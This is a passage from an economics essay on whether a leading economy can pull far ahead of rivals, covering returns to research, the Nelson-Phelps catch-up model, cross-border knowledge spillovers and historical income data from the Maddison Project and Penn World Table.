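One could also doubt that growth slowed, since the productivity figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from a different source than the later ones. If growth had stayed constant and the extra researchers had been useless, φ would be exactly 1. For φ to be above 1, growth would have to have risen since the 1930s, or the total amount of useful research would have to have fallen. Growth did not rise, and it is very hard to believe that the total amount of useful research fell.

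### What is left of the puzzle

If φ is below 1, the puzzle's first premise is false for national economies. The relative gap between two countries with equal numbers of researchers would shrink, even if neither learned from the other.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with a simple model. Technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, so a fixed number of inventors needs twice as long for each step. Suppose one country is a step ahead of another, and the follower needs 100 years to climb that step. The leader needs 200 years for its next one, so when the follower arrives, the leader is only half a step ahead. After the follower climbs another step, the lead is a quarter of a step.

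The table applies the estimates of φ to the earlier example of two isolated economies with equal and constant numbers of researchers. The leader starts 10% ahead, and the follower initially grows at 2% a year.

| Basis of the estimate | φ | Lead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| American record, λ = 1 | −2.1 | 2.6% |
| American record, λ = 0.5 | −0.8 | 3.7% |
| Kremer | 0.4 | 6.2% |
| American record, λ = 0 | 0.5 | 6.7% |

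The lead shrinks in every row, and the leader would have to do more research than the follower to keep it. With φ at −2.1 and λ at 1, staying 10% ahead indefinitely would take about 34% more researchers than the follower has.

This is a simpler answer to Yudkowsky's question than his own. More knowledge does not bring faster growth, so we don't need the spread of knowledge between countries to explain why the leading nation fails to pull away from an equally large rival. Yudkowsky probably would not have minded much, since he also doubted that growth could be very fast while brains stayed the same.

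The spread of knowledge can still be important, because countries differ greatly in how much research they do. With an r of 0.32, an isolated country with ten times as many researchers would end up about twice as productive. Kremer's values also allow for each person becoming more inventive in a larger population. With those values, ten times as many people would eventually mean a hundred times the level of technology. Rich countries with small populations are nowhere near that far behind the United States. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

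## How imported knowledge limits a lead

Diffusion matters most for countries like Belgium, which do far less research than the leader. If φ were above 1, diffusion would also matter between equally large economies, because it could stop their levels of knowledge from diverging.

In both cases, the size of the lead depends on how fast the follower learns what others know, compared with how fast the frontier advances.

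### The catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wrote down a simple model of this. They were thinking mainly of managers and farmers, but economists have since applied it to countries. Let *T* be the frontier, which they defined as the level of technology that would be in use if every new technique spread instantly. Let *A* be the level the follower actually uses. Each year the follower closes a fixed share *c* of the gap:

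dA/dt = c(T − A)

The follower does no research of its own. Suppose the frontier stays at 100, the follower starts at 50, and *c* is 5% a year. The follower adds about 2.5 in the first year, which is 5% growth. As it approaches 100, it has less left to copy, so its growth slows. If nobody discovers anything new, diffusion eventually removes the whole lead.

When the frontier keeps growing at a rate *g*, the follower never reaches it. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the frontier. One that is very close has little to copy and grows more slowly. In between there is a level at which both grow at the same rate, and the follower ends up there wherever it started:

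A/T = c/(c + g)

With *c* at 5% and *g* at 2%, the follower settles at 5/7, or 71%, of the frontier. The gap is then 29% of the frontier, and 5% of that gap is just enough for the follower to grow by 2%.

So a country that discovers nothing can grow as fast as the frontier indefinitely. Faster copying raises its level but not its long-run growth rate. If the copying rate *c* doubled to 10%, the country would grow faster for a while, then settle at 83% of the frontier and grow at 2% again.

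### When the frontier speeds up

Rearranging the formula gives a lead of 1 + g/c, so the lead depends on the ratio of the two rates. In the example, the lead is 1.4, which means the frontier is 40% ahead.

If the frontier speeds up to 30% a year and *c* does not change, the follower eventually falls to 5/35, or 14%, of the frontier, so the lead rises from 1.4 to 7. The follower falls quickly, to 43% after two years and 24% after five.

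After five years, the follower's technology is about 52% better than it was at the start, whereas it would have improved by only about 10% if the frontier had kept growing at 2%. The follower's growth rate also climbs towards 30%. But frontier technology has more than quadrupled over the same five years.

To stay at 71%, the follower would need a *c* of 75%. In this equation the average wait for a new technique is 1/c, so the wait would have to fall from 20 years to 16 months. Diffusion keeps a lead small only if it is fast relative to the frontier's growth. The small leads between rich countries are therefore fairly weak evidence of what would happen at much higher growth rates, unless we also know how *c* would change.

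Even slow diffusion caps the lead if frontier growth is steady. With no diffusion and no research of its own, the follower would keep falling further behind, but with a *c* of 5% it stops falling behind at 14%. If frontier growth keeps rising, as it would with φ above 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the lead keeps growing too, unless copying also speeds up.

Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which the follower uses exactly what the frontier had a fixed number of years ago. Faster growth hurts the follower much more in this model. A fixed delay of 16.8 years also puts it at 71% of a frontier that grows at 2%, but at 30% growth the same delay leaves it at 0.6%, behind by a factor of 156. They thought it unreasonable to assume that the delay would stay the same no matter how profitable the missing techniques became. This seems right, since a firm has more reason to hurry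 when its machines are ten times worse than the best available than when they are 10% worse.

An essay on the blog ChatGDP about AI and poor countries gives a reason why the delay might shorten. In its model, employers buy a machine once it becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose that machines are ten times more expensive relative to wages in one country than in another. The first country adopts them after the second, once their cost has fallen another tenfold, which takes about ten years if the cost halves every three years. By the same formula, it would take only 3.3 years if the cost halved every year. The delay shrinks as technology improves faster, so acceleration need not increase the lead as it would if the delay were fixed. The essay's main scenario nonetheless uses a fixed delay of ten years.

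### When knowledge stays inside a country

In the cases discussed so far, the follower could eventually copy anything. In a series of models from 1990 and 1991, the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman compared this situation with one in which research helps only the country that does it.

*Hysteresis in the Trade Pattern* (Grossman and Helpman, 1990) models two countries that have the same number of equally able workers and may differ only in how much research they have already done. Workers can invent new products, manufacture products that their country has already invented, or make traditional goods. Each invention adds to knowledge only in the country where it was made. Inventing a new product takes half as much labour in a country that has invented 200 products as in one that has invented 100.

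If wages are the same in both countries, a new product is worth the same in either, but it costs twice as much to invent in the country that started late. Investors therefore pay for research only in the leading country. Research there gets even cheaper, while workers in the other country move into making traditional goods. As a result, they write, "a country that begins ahead, stays ahead".

Lower wages do not let the follower catch up. If people spend enough of their income on the newer products, wages eventually become higher in the leading country. The follower may then do some research for a while because its labour is cheaper, but it still invents more slowly than the leader, and in time its research stops. In theory, both countries could keep inventing at the same rate, but the slightest difference between them would end this balance.

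In this model, the lead grows because trade and investment move all the research to one side, not because φ is above 1. The model assumes that research costs fall in proportion to knowledge, which amounts to a φ of exactly 1 and would by itself keep the relative lead constant. The leader would have a cost advantage at any φ above 0. At the φ of about −2 that the American record seems to imply, research would be cheaper in the country that had done less of it, so the argument would favour that country instead.

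In a companion model, the two countries draw on a single world stock of knowledge, so starting earlier gives neither an advantage in research. A country with relatively more skilled workers still does more research and its output grows faster, but this depends on its present workers, not its history.

In the model with national knowledge, households in the two countries with the same initial wealth do equally well if wages stay equal, because they can buy the same products and invest in the same firms. The late starter's government can also reverse the ranking by subsidising research until the country overtakes the leader, and the country stays ahead after the subsidy ends. Grossman and Helpman doubt that this would usually make its people better off when wages are equal, because the subsidy moves research to the country where it is initially more expensive.

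They add that reality undoubtedly lies between the two extremes. Even partial diffusion limits how far ahead the leader can get. Suppose a foreign invention adds a quarter as much to local knowledge as a domestic one. The follower's knowledge then rises by at least a quarter as much as the leader's, however many products the leader invents, so the leader can never have more than about four times the follower's knowledge (unless it already did). The leader might still do most of the research, because its costs are lower.

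The effect of trade on a lead also depends on whether ideas cross borders along with goods. In *Trade, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1990), trade brings people into contact with foreign researchers and businesses, which adds to local knowledge. But trade can widen a gap if research knowledge stays within each country. *Globalization and Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 2015) describes a model of this case by the economist Robert Feenstra. When trade opens, products from the faster innovator make research less profitable in the slower country, which then innovates even less. Trade figures are therefore a poor measure of how knowledge spreads without some evidence of what people learn from the trade.

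### Why countries that do research grow at the same rate

The catch-up equation does not explain why any country would pay for research. If foreign technology arrives free, a country might as well wait for it. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) raise this basic problem in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* and conclude that imitation must have some cost, or innovation some advantage, because otherwise there would be no new technology to spread.

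In Howitt's (2000) model, from *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, a country must do research to import knowledge. Each of its industries uses technology of a certain age until research in that industry succeeds. The industry then jumps to the world frontier, using ideas that may have come from anywhere. A country that does more research therefore updates its industries more often.

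His equation has the same form as the catch-up equation, with the rate of successful research in place of *c*. If each industry has a 5% chance of an update each year and the frontier grows at 2%, the country settles at 71% of the frontier. If it does enough research to raise the chance to 10%, it settles at 83%. In either case it then grows at 2%, because when updates are less frequent, the old technology is further out of date and each update brings a bigger jump.

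This is why countries that do research grow at the same rate even if some do much more than others. Research that would permanently raise an isolated country's growth instead raises its level relative to other countries, and also raises growth for the whole world, though possibly only slightly. In this model, a country that does no research cannot use foreign ideas, so it stagnates.

The leader also imports knowledge. Suppose it updates each industry at 20% a year and the follower at 5%. If the frontier grows at 2%, the leader is at 91% of the frontier and the follower at 71%, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.27. If the frontier grows at 30%, they fall to 40% and 14%, and the lead rises to a factor of 2.8. However fast the frontier grows, the lead can never exceed a factor of 4, the ratio of their research rates (20% to 5%).

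That limit is far more reassuring than the result of the original catch-up equation, where the lead grows without bound as *g* rises. But it relies on the assumption that anyone who succeeds in research gets full access to the world's best technology. If the leader could keep its best ideas to itself, successful rivals would advance only to the best technology still available to them.

### Absorptive capacity

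Access to knowledge is also of little use to people who cannot understand it. Economists call a country's or firm's ability to recognise, learn and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Nelson and Phelps had in mind American farmers, who could learn about new seeds and methods from farm journals, the radio and the Department of Agriculture. More educated farmers tended to adopt the useful ones earlier, while others often waited until a friend had tried them successfully. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, *c* therefore rises with education.

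Some of the correlation might be spurious, because progressive and prosperous families could both educate their children and raise them to try new things.

Countries have trouble importing technology partly because much technological knowledge is tacit, so people learn it through experience and cannot easily write it down. A method may also need changing to suit local conditions. *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation* (Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, 2002) treats this adaptation as a form of technological investment in its own right. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes calculate that five countries did over 80% of the world's formal research and development in 1996, and eleven did over 95%. Many other countries kept up anyway, so they must have put considerable effort into learning and adapting foreign technology.

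A country that falls behind may also lose the ability to catch up. Its teachers know less about modern methods, its laboratories are older, and its students learn where the newest technology is unfamiliar. As the frontier advances, the same amount of schooling produces fewer of the skills needed to adopt new technology. In one model, this splits countries into three groups. The top group does research at the frontier. The middle group adapts foreign technology and grows as fast as the top group in the long run, but at a lower level. In the bottom group, the ability to learn declines faster than the opportunity to learn increases, so the gap between those countries and the frontier grows without limit.

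In the original equation, diffusion contributes c(T/A − 1) to the follower's growth rate, so a country a hundred times behind the frontier should grow at almost 500% a year when *c* is 5%. No country has ever grown that fast. In the logistic version that Benhabib and Spiegel compare with it, copying gets harder in proportion to the distance from the frontier. Diffusion then contributes c(1 − A/T), which is never more than *c*. If the frontier grows faster than *c*, a follower with no research of its own keeps falling further behind.

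The table shows where the follower settles, as a percentage of the frontier's level. When the frontier grows at 2%, the follower settles at 71% in every version.

| Frontier growth | Catch-up equation, c = 5% | Fixed delay of 16.8 years | Logistic version, c = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 5% | 50% | 43% | 29% |
| 30% | 14% | 0.6% | Falls towards zero |

These models predict similar leads when the frontier grows at 2% but very different outcomes at 30%, so we can't tell which model is right from the size of the lead at 2% growth.

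Benhabib and Spiegel estimated an equation that allows for both the original and the logistic version, using productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. The data favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 had fallen further behind by 1995, while most of the countries above it had gained ground. The estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years by then because Americans had become more educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

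The 22 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they estimated the threshold from the same growth figures, and they say it isn't a formal test. Countries with very little schooling in 1960 also tended to have other problems, which may explain some of the slow growth attributed to low schooling. The general claim that being further behind does not always mean catching up faster seems safer than the exact threshold. None of this suggests that the leading economies would have trouble learning from each other, since all of them were far above the threshold.

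### How much knowledge crosses borders

The best-known measurement comes from Coe and Helpman's *International R&D Spillovers* (1993). They studied 22 countries (Israel and 21 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries) from 1971 to 1990. For each country, they added up past research spending, less depreciation, to get a stock of domestic research. They then calculated a foreign stock as the average of its trade partners' stocks, weighted by how much it imported from each.

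"International R&D Spillovers" (Coe and Helpman, 1995) found that accumulated domestic and foreign research both had large effects on a country's total factor productivity, and that the effects of foreign research were particularly large in smaller countries. About a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies went to their trade partners.

Most of the benefit stayed at home, but the quarter that went abroad can still matter a great deal to a small country. For example, a large country's research might produce benefits worth 100, with 25 going abroad and 5 of those reaching a small partner. If the small country's own research is worth 4, it gains more from this one partner than from all of its own researchers.

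In the 1995 version of *International R&D Spillovers*, Coe and Helpman found that economies more open to trade benefited more from foreign research. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister repeated the analysis with newer methods in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (2009), and the main results held, including when they accounted for education. They also found that the size of the spillovers depended on institutions such as patent protection and the origins of a country's legal system, which fits the idea that access to knowledge is not enough by itself.

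In a 1999 study, Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents instead of imports to infer how ideas spread among the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain. Applying for a patent abroad costs money, so inventors mostly do it where they expect someone to use the idea. Eaton and Kortum combined these choices with data on research and productivity. They estimated that foreign research was about two-thirds as potent as domestic research, and that the United States and Japan together accounted for at least two-thirds of productivity growth in each of the five countries. For France or Britain, that means most growth came from other countries' discoveries. Patents miss a lot, however, especially tacit knowledge and anything firms keep secret.

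Coe and Helpman's quarter and Eaton and Kortum's two-thirds can both be right because they measure different things. The first is the share of the benefits of research that goes to countries other than the one doing it. The second is the effect of foreign research on a country relative to the effect of domestic research. Neither estimate is close to no diffusion or perfect diffusion.

In Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare's calibrated growth model from 2005, most income above subsistence depends on knowledge spreading between countries. This is plausible, since no country could have discovered all of modern technology alone in the same time. But the estimate requires imagining a world in which countries do research in isolation, which has never existed, and the result depends heavily on how the model represents that research.

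Knowledge also spreads less to distant countries. Wolfgang Keller estimated in 2002 how much research in the leading economies raised productivity in industries elsewhere, using data from 1970 to 1995. The benefit halved with about every 1,200 kilometres of distance, though distance became considerably less important over the period. In an earlier survey, *International Technology Diffusion* (2001), he gave particular attention to trade and foreign direct investment as channels. A multinational firm can bring in methods that its local employees later take to other employers, so the movement of a few people may matter more than a large volume of trade in goods.

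### How long adoption takes

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays directly, by looking at when 166 countries started using 15 technologies over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster.

At 2% annual growth, a fixed lag of 45 years would leave a follower at only 41% of the frontier. That figure is a misleading estimate of the gap between leading economies, because the 45-year average includes poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions. The lag is also measured from a technology's invention, which may be long before even the leader used it much.

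Comin and Martí Mestieri later distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how much people use it there. ChatGDP reports their results for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The delay before a technology reaches poor countries has been shrinking. They got personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich countries, and the internet roughly six years after. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives has been widening.

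Shorter delays therefore do not show that *c* has risen. Productivity depends on how many farms have tractors, and the first tractor adds very little. An idea may reach a country almost immediately, while the machines, electricity and trained workers it requires take decades. The blog gives the example of smartphones, which took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa, even though they are fairly cheap consumer products that need much less supporting equipment than a factory.

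The catch-up equation gives a rough idea of how fast a leading economy must copy knowledge to stay near the frontier. A country that did no research and stayed at 90% of a frontier growing at 2% would need a *c* of 18%, or an average wait of about five and a half years. Rich countries also do research, so they can stay that close with slower copying. If frontier growth rose to 30% and *c* stayed at 18%, the country that did no research would fall to 38% of the frontier. To stay at 90%, it would need an average wait of less than five months.

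### Why spillovers are hard to identify

For all of these estimates, economists can observe research in one country and productivity in another, but they cannot observe ideas spreading between the two, so they must infer whether the research raised the productivity.

Foreign research and domestic productivity may rise together because they have a common cause. When cheap computer chips made many kinds of research promising at once, several countries could have increased research and become more productive even if they had learned nothing from each other. Research stocks also rose over time in most rich countries, so almost any weighted average of foreign stocks will rise along with productivity, even if the weights are arbitrary.

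In 1998, Keller tested whether trade carries these spillovers by replacing the real import shares in Coe and Helpman's study with random ones. On average, the random shares produced larger estimated spillovers and a better fit. This undermines the claim that the original results identified trade as the channel, but it doesn't rule out an effect of foreign research, since knowledge may spread by routes other than imports. Estimates for individual countries also vary widely, so the average effect may describe few of them well.

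Grossman and Helpman thought in 2015 that economists could be reasonably confident that international spillovers exist and are far from complete, but still knew little about how important they are compared with other causes of growth. Natural experiments are rare, and few periods have been long enough to count as the long run. Countries that trade with each other also affect each other, so they are not independent cases.

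These estimates are also hard to apply to much faster growth. Income per head at the frontier has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century, so the record shows very little about how *c* changes with *g*. Copying might speed up because there is more to gain from it, or it might not, because people still need time to learn and to build things. Adoption delays shortened over two centuries in which growth sped up, but transport, communication and schooling also improved enormously, and any of these improvements could have shortened the delays without faster growth at the frontier.

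## How far leading economies have pulled ahead

Over the past four centuries, growth in the leading economies has risen from almost nothing to nearly 2% a year. Leads have also grown, as we would expect if faster growth makes them larger, but mostly those of rich countries over poor ones. The poorest countries are much further behind than they were in 1800, while no leader has stayed very far ahead of its nearest followers for long.

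The Maddison Project estimates income per head for 169 countries. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024) describes its current release, which runs to 2022. The other standard source, the Penn World Table, starts in 1950, and its current version covers 185 countries up to 2023 (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published*, 2025). Tables that Bolt and van Zanden prepared for the OECD have the most convenient figures for comparing leaders with followers over two centuries. They run from 1820 to 2016, in dollars at 2011 prices.

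The early figures are rough. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* repeats the compilers' warning that no country has official statistics fully covering its output before 1900. The estimates also depend heavily on which year's prices are used. Working backwards from 2011 prices makes Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, probably because oil was so expensive in 2011. Bolt and van Zanden therefore rely mainly on 1990 prices for the earlier periods, which give estimates closer to independent comparisons.

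Income per head is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Australia was richer per head than both Britain and the United States in 1880, but it had a small population with a lot of land, wool and gold, and hardly anyone would call it the technological leader.

### Holland, Britain and the United States

In 1600, income per head was about 2.5 times as high in Holland (about $4,270) as in England ($1,690), according to the Maddison Project's 2020 estimates. By 1800 it had slipped to $4,180 in Holland and risen to $3,340 in Britain, and by 1820 Britain was ahead. Some of the early Dutch lead arises because the Dutch figures before 1807 cover only Holland, which was richer than the other provinces, as Our World in Data explains.

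Even so, the Netherlands, then the leading economy, went two centuries without growing, and England overtook it after starting with less than half its income. This is hard to reconcile with strongly increasing returns to knowledge, although Dutch income in 1600 probably depended more on shipping and trade than on knowledge that England lacked.

Britain and France had about the same income in 1600. Britain was 44% ahead by 1700 and nearly twice as rich in both 1800 and 1870. Hanson claims that Britain did not gain much on Western Europe by starting the industrial revolution. This is about right for France after 1800, but Britain had already gained a great deal by then. Britain also gained on some other neighbours, as its lead over the Western European average, which includes Britain itself, rose from 43% in 1820 to 77% in 1870 before falling to 50% by 1910.

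Germany had half of Britain's income in 1870 and reached Britain's 1870 level in about 1913, a lag of 43 years. That is a long lag between two countries whose people could visit each other's factories and read each other's books.

Britain's lead over the United States was much smaller. Bolt and van Zanden put it at 21% in 1870. The two countries were level in about 1880, and by 1907–09 Americans were 26% richer. Maddison's original figures had the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth century, but comparisons of what incomes could buy at the time suggest an earlier date. The economists Marianne Ward and John Devereux argue that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* objects that the Maddison Project adjusted its series to fit some of their estimates and ignored earlier, more comprehensive ones.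 If Ward and Devereux are right, Britain's lead over its closest large rival at the height of its industrial power was smaller than 21% and may have been zero.

The American lead was largest around the Second World War. In 1950 the United States was 38% richer than Britain, about twice as rich as Western Europe, and five times as rich as Japan. Much of this lead came from bombing and invasion elsewhere, so it does not show how the lead would have developed without the war.

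Growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for a long time. British income per head grew by 1.1% a year from 1820 to 1870. American income per head grew at the same rate from 1880 to 1930, then by 2.1% a year to 1980 and 1.6% to 2016. The periods are somewhat arbitrary, since 1930 was already a bad year, but growth sped up only once, in the middle of the twentieth century. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) mentions recent signs of stagnation in the richest countries.

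### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

A country's share of world output depends on its population as well as its income per head. Forethought says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output.

Maddison's 2007 estimates give the following shares for the United Kingdom:

| Year | Share of world output |
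|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% |
| 1600 | 1.8% |
| 1700 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 9.0% |
| 1913 | 8.2% |

The share rose eightfold only if measured from 1500, about two and a half centuries before the industrial revolution. It roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870. It did not quite double from 1820 to 1870, when railways and steam-powered factories spread across the country.

About half of the rise in the United Kingdom's share of world output after 1700 came from its growing share of the world's people, which went from 1.4% to 2.5%. Its income per head rose from 2 times the world average to about 3.7 times. The whole British Empire had about 24% of world output in 1870, but half of that was India, which Britain had conquered and which was one of the poorer parts of the world. The empire's share therefore reflects how much Britain ruled and is very weak evidence about its lead in knowledge.

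Forethought's 70% presumably comes from multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, about 1 to 3, by eight. This gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output. The American share itself can't be multiplied by eight, because it is already a quarter and the result would exceed 100%. Using the threefold rise since 1700 instead, the same method gives about 50%.

The American share of world output peaked at around 27% in 1950 and fell to 19% by 2008, even though American income per head more than tripled in that time. Other countries grew faster, partly because they had more to copy.

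### Followers that caught up

The next table shows income per head as a percentage of the leader's, using Bolt and van Zanden's figures. The leader is Britain in 1870 and the United States in the other years.

| | 1870 | 1950 | 1980 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 57% | 48% | 71% | 73% |
| Japan | 27% | 20% | 72% | 71% |
| Latin America | 23% | 24% | 29% | 27% |
| China | 16% | 5% | 7% | 24% |
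| South and South-East Asia | 15% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 14% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

Japan's income per head grew by 8.4% a year between 1950 and 1970, about four times as fast as in the United States, which was at the frontier. The history of Japan's firms leaves little doubt that it borrowed its knowledge, though the growth figures alone do not prove this. The company that became Sony, for example, licensed the transistor from the American firm Western Electric in the early 1950s. By 1990 Japan's income per head was 81% of the American level, but that share has since fallen.

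South Korea started later and from a lower level. Its income per head was about 9% of the American level in 1960, 14% in 1973, 48% in 1995 and 69% in 2018. A country can evidently close most of the gap with the frontier within one working life, which it could hardly do if it had to rediscover everything itself.

China hardly gained on the United States between 1950 and 1980, but its income then rose from 7% of the American level to 24% by 2016. The speed of this catch-up is uncertain because the two main data sets disagree about Chinese growth. The Maddison Project uses the economist Harry Wu's growth estimates, which are generally lower than the official ones. The Penn World Table also used them until 2025, when the Groningen Growth and Development Centre switched it to the official figures. Both series must end at China's present income, so lower growth estimates imply that China was richer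 in the 1950s and has caught up less since then.

In 2013 Yudkowsky compared China's growth of about 8% a year with Australia's 3%. In 2025 China officially grew by 5% and Australia by about 2%, so his comparison still holds, though the gap in total growth has narrowed. The gap per person is larger, because China's population is shrinking while Australia's is growing by well over 1% a year. China's slowdown is what one would expect of a country with less left to copy, but its property slump and ageing workforce would also have slowed growth.

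Western Europe's catch-up with the United States stopped around 1980. Its income rose from 48% of the American level in 1950 to 71% in 1980, but had reached only 73% by 2016. Although this gap barely changed after 1980, the lag in years grew from 15 to 24 because both economies were growing more slowly. Western Europe's income in 1980 matched that of the United States in about 1965, and its income in 2016 matched that of the United States in about 1992.

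More recent income figures look similar. The IMF estimates 2026 income per head, adjusted for prices, at about $77,000 in Germany and $69,000 in France. The United States was already at about $90,000 in 2025. Germany is therefore at no more than 85% of the American level and France at no more than 76%, compared with 84% and 70% in 2016. The two sets of figures use different price surveys, so small changes between them mean little.

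Europe does worse on output per hour, which is closer to what economists mean by the knowledge stock. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, labour productivity in the European Union rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. The American lead grew from about 5% to more than 25% in less than thirty years, even though Europeans could read the same papers and buy much of the same equipment.

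This seems to be the best recent evidence that a leader can pull away from other rich countries. Draghi attributes the gap mainly to the technology sector, and says productivity growth was broadly similar elsewhere in the economy. But it isn't clear that Europeans lacked the knowledge. American technology firms also had a larger home market and more venture capital. Once those firms had users all over the world, a European company would have struggled to replace them even with equally good engineers.

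### Followers that fell behind

*The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) describes the nineteenth century as the period of the Great Divergence, when incomes rose in the industrialising countries and stagnated or fell in China, India and Africa. According to Bolt and van Zanden's figures, Western Europe was 2.5 times as rich as South and South-East Asia in 1820 and almost 7 times as rich in 1950. It was about 3 times as rich as sub-Saharan Africa in 1820 and 11 times as rich in 2016.

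The best-known account of how far leading economies have pulled ahead is the economist Lant Pritchett's 1997 article *Divergence, Big Time*. He estimated that the richest country had about 9 times the income per head of the poorest in 1870 and 45 times in 1990. Nobody has good figures for the poorest countries in 1870, so he assumed their incomes were at least the minimum people need to stay alive, which limits how large the gap could have been that year.

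We can apply his argument to the table. Income per head in Sub-Saharan Africa was about 7% of the leader's in 2016. If the ratio had been the same in 1870, income per head there would have been about $400 a year, less than the $600 to $700 that bare subsistence cost. So the gap must have widened, even though the African estimates before 1950 are highly speculative.

Mali's income per head was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The 1800 ratio is a guess based on West Africa as a whole, and could have been anywhere from a quarter to a sixth. If Britain's income per head rose about 11-fold over this period, Mali's a little more than doubled. Some modern knowledge clearly reached Mali, but not enough to stop the relative gap from widening.

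Conquest may explain part of the divergence. Milanovic notes that it coincided with the European conquest of most of Africa, the colonisation of India and growing foreign control over China. Industrial countries used their lead to gain power over others, and colonial governments had little reason to help local firms compete with firms in the colonising country. The size of the gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how slowly ideas spread without interference.

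### The dispute over convergence since 1990

In the 1990s most growth economists accepted that poor countries were not catching up on average. Some were, like South Korea, but others were falling behind. Two papers in 2021 argued that poor countries had since begun to catch up on average.

Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found that poorer countries had been growing faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Economists call this unconditional convergence, because it holds without adjusting for differences in schooling, government or anything else. Patel and his colleagues credited it mainly to faster and steadier growth in the developing world. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found a trend towards convergence since about 1990 and actual convergence since about 2000, and thought that slower growth in rich countries had contributed too.

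Kremer, Willis and You estimated that income gaps between countries were closing by only about 0.7% a year in the decade to 2015. At that rate, a typical gap in log income takes a century to halve, so a country with a sixteenth of the leader's income would have a quarter of it a hundred years later.

In a published comment, Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina objected to comparing countries without allowing for lasting differences between them. If each country is moving towards its own long-run income level, and bad institutions make that level low in some countries, then a simple comparison of rich and poor countries mixes up how fast they approach those levels with how far apart the levels are. When Acemoglu and Molina allowed for lasting differences, they found no clear evidence that convergence had become faster.

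Both sides could be right, since they are asking different questions. Poor countries did grow faster than rich ones on average after 2000. But if each country is converging to its own income level, poor countries may stop catching up before they reach the frontier. Kremer, Willis and You themselves found that policies and institutions became more alike across countries over the same period, so the convergence may be partly due to better government as well as borrowed technology.

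Events since 2015 make the trend look less secure. In 2024 the World Bank reported that half of the 75 poorest countries eligible for its cheapest loans were falling further behind the richest economies, for the first time this century. In January 2026 it estimated that about one in four developing economies still had a lower income per head than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had a higher one. The pandemic, debt and wars account for much of this, and a few bad years are not enough to show whether the trend has ended.

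Incomes have converged more if one counts people instead of countries. A test of whether countries converge gives Mali and China equal weight, though China has about sixty times as many people. China and India have more than a third of the world's population, so their growth has greatly reduced inequality between the world's people since the 1990s.

### Do larger countries have an advantage?

Large countries are not much richer than small ones, as they should be if countries had to rely on their own ideas. In 2006 the economist Andrew Rose compared more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000. He found that small countries traded more, but he found no other systematic differences, including in income.

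In 1950, Sweden and Britain had incomes per person within 3% of each other, and Britain had about seven times as many people. By 2016, Sweden was 20% richer per person. Many other things affected the two countries, but having seven times as many potential inventors evidently did not give Britain much of an advantage.

Denmark has about 6 million people and roughly the same income per head as the United States, which has about 57 times as many people. If each country had used only its own ideas, with the same share of people in research and an r of 0.32 (the value implied by the American research record when λ is 1), the United States would eventually have been about 3.7 times as productive as Denmark. Denmark's actual income is much easier to explain if Danes use American, German and Japanese ideas as well as their own.

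This is better evidence for diffusion than the closeness of France and Britain, which a φ below 1 would explain by itself.

Another explanation comes from Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez (2016), who examined why standard models give large countries too great an advantage. These models treat a country as a single place, so that a firm in Maine can sell in California as cheaply as next door. But moving goods within a large country is costly. The United States is a collection of regions with imperfect access to one another, so it benefits less from its size than the models predict.

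For Denmark, their model with international trade but no internal trade costs predicts income per head at 40% of the American level, whereas the actual figure in their data was 94%. Adding internal trade costs raises the prediction to 81%, which removes most of the discrepancy without any extra diffusion of ideas to Denmark. The remaining 13 percentage points might come from foreign knowledge, good government or something else the model leaves out.

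Both explanations seem partly right. Internal frictions reduce the advantage of being large, so the 27% calculated for an isolated Denmark is probably too low. But trade in the model already lets Danes buy goods that embody foreign ideas, and it is very hard to believe that 6 million isolated people would have invented modern medicine, aircraft and computers by now.

### How well one rate of diffusion fits

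Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation gives a simple test of how much diffusion can explain. With copying at 5% a year and frontier growth at 2%, as before, every follower should approach 71% of the frontier. The test assumes that income per head stands in for knowledge, and it starts each follower from its actual position.

| | Starting point | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1950–1980 | 48% | 69% | 71% |
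| Japan, 1950–1980 | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| China, 1980–2016 | 7% | 66% | 24% |
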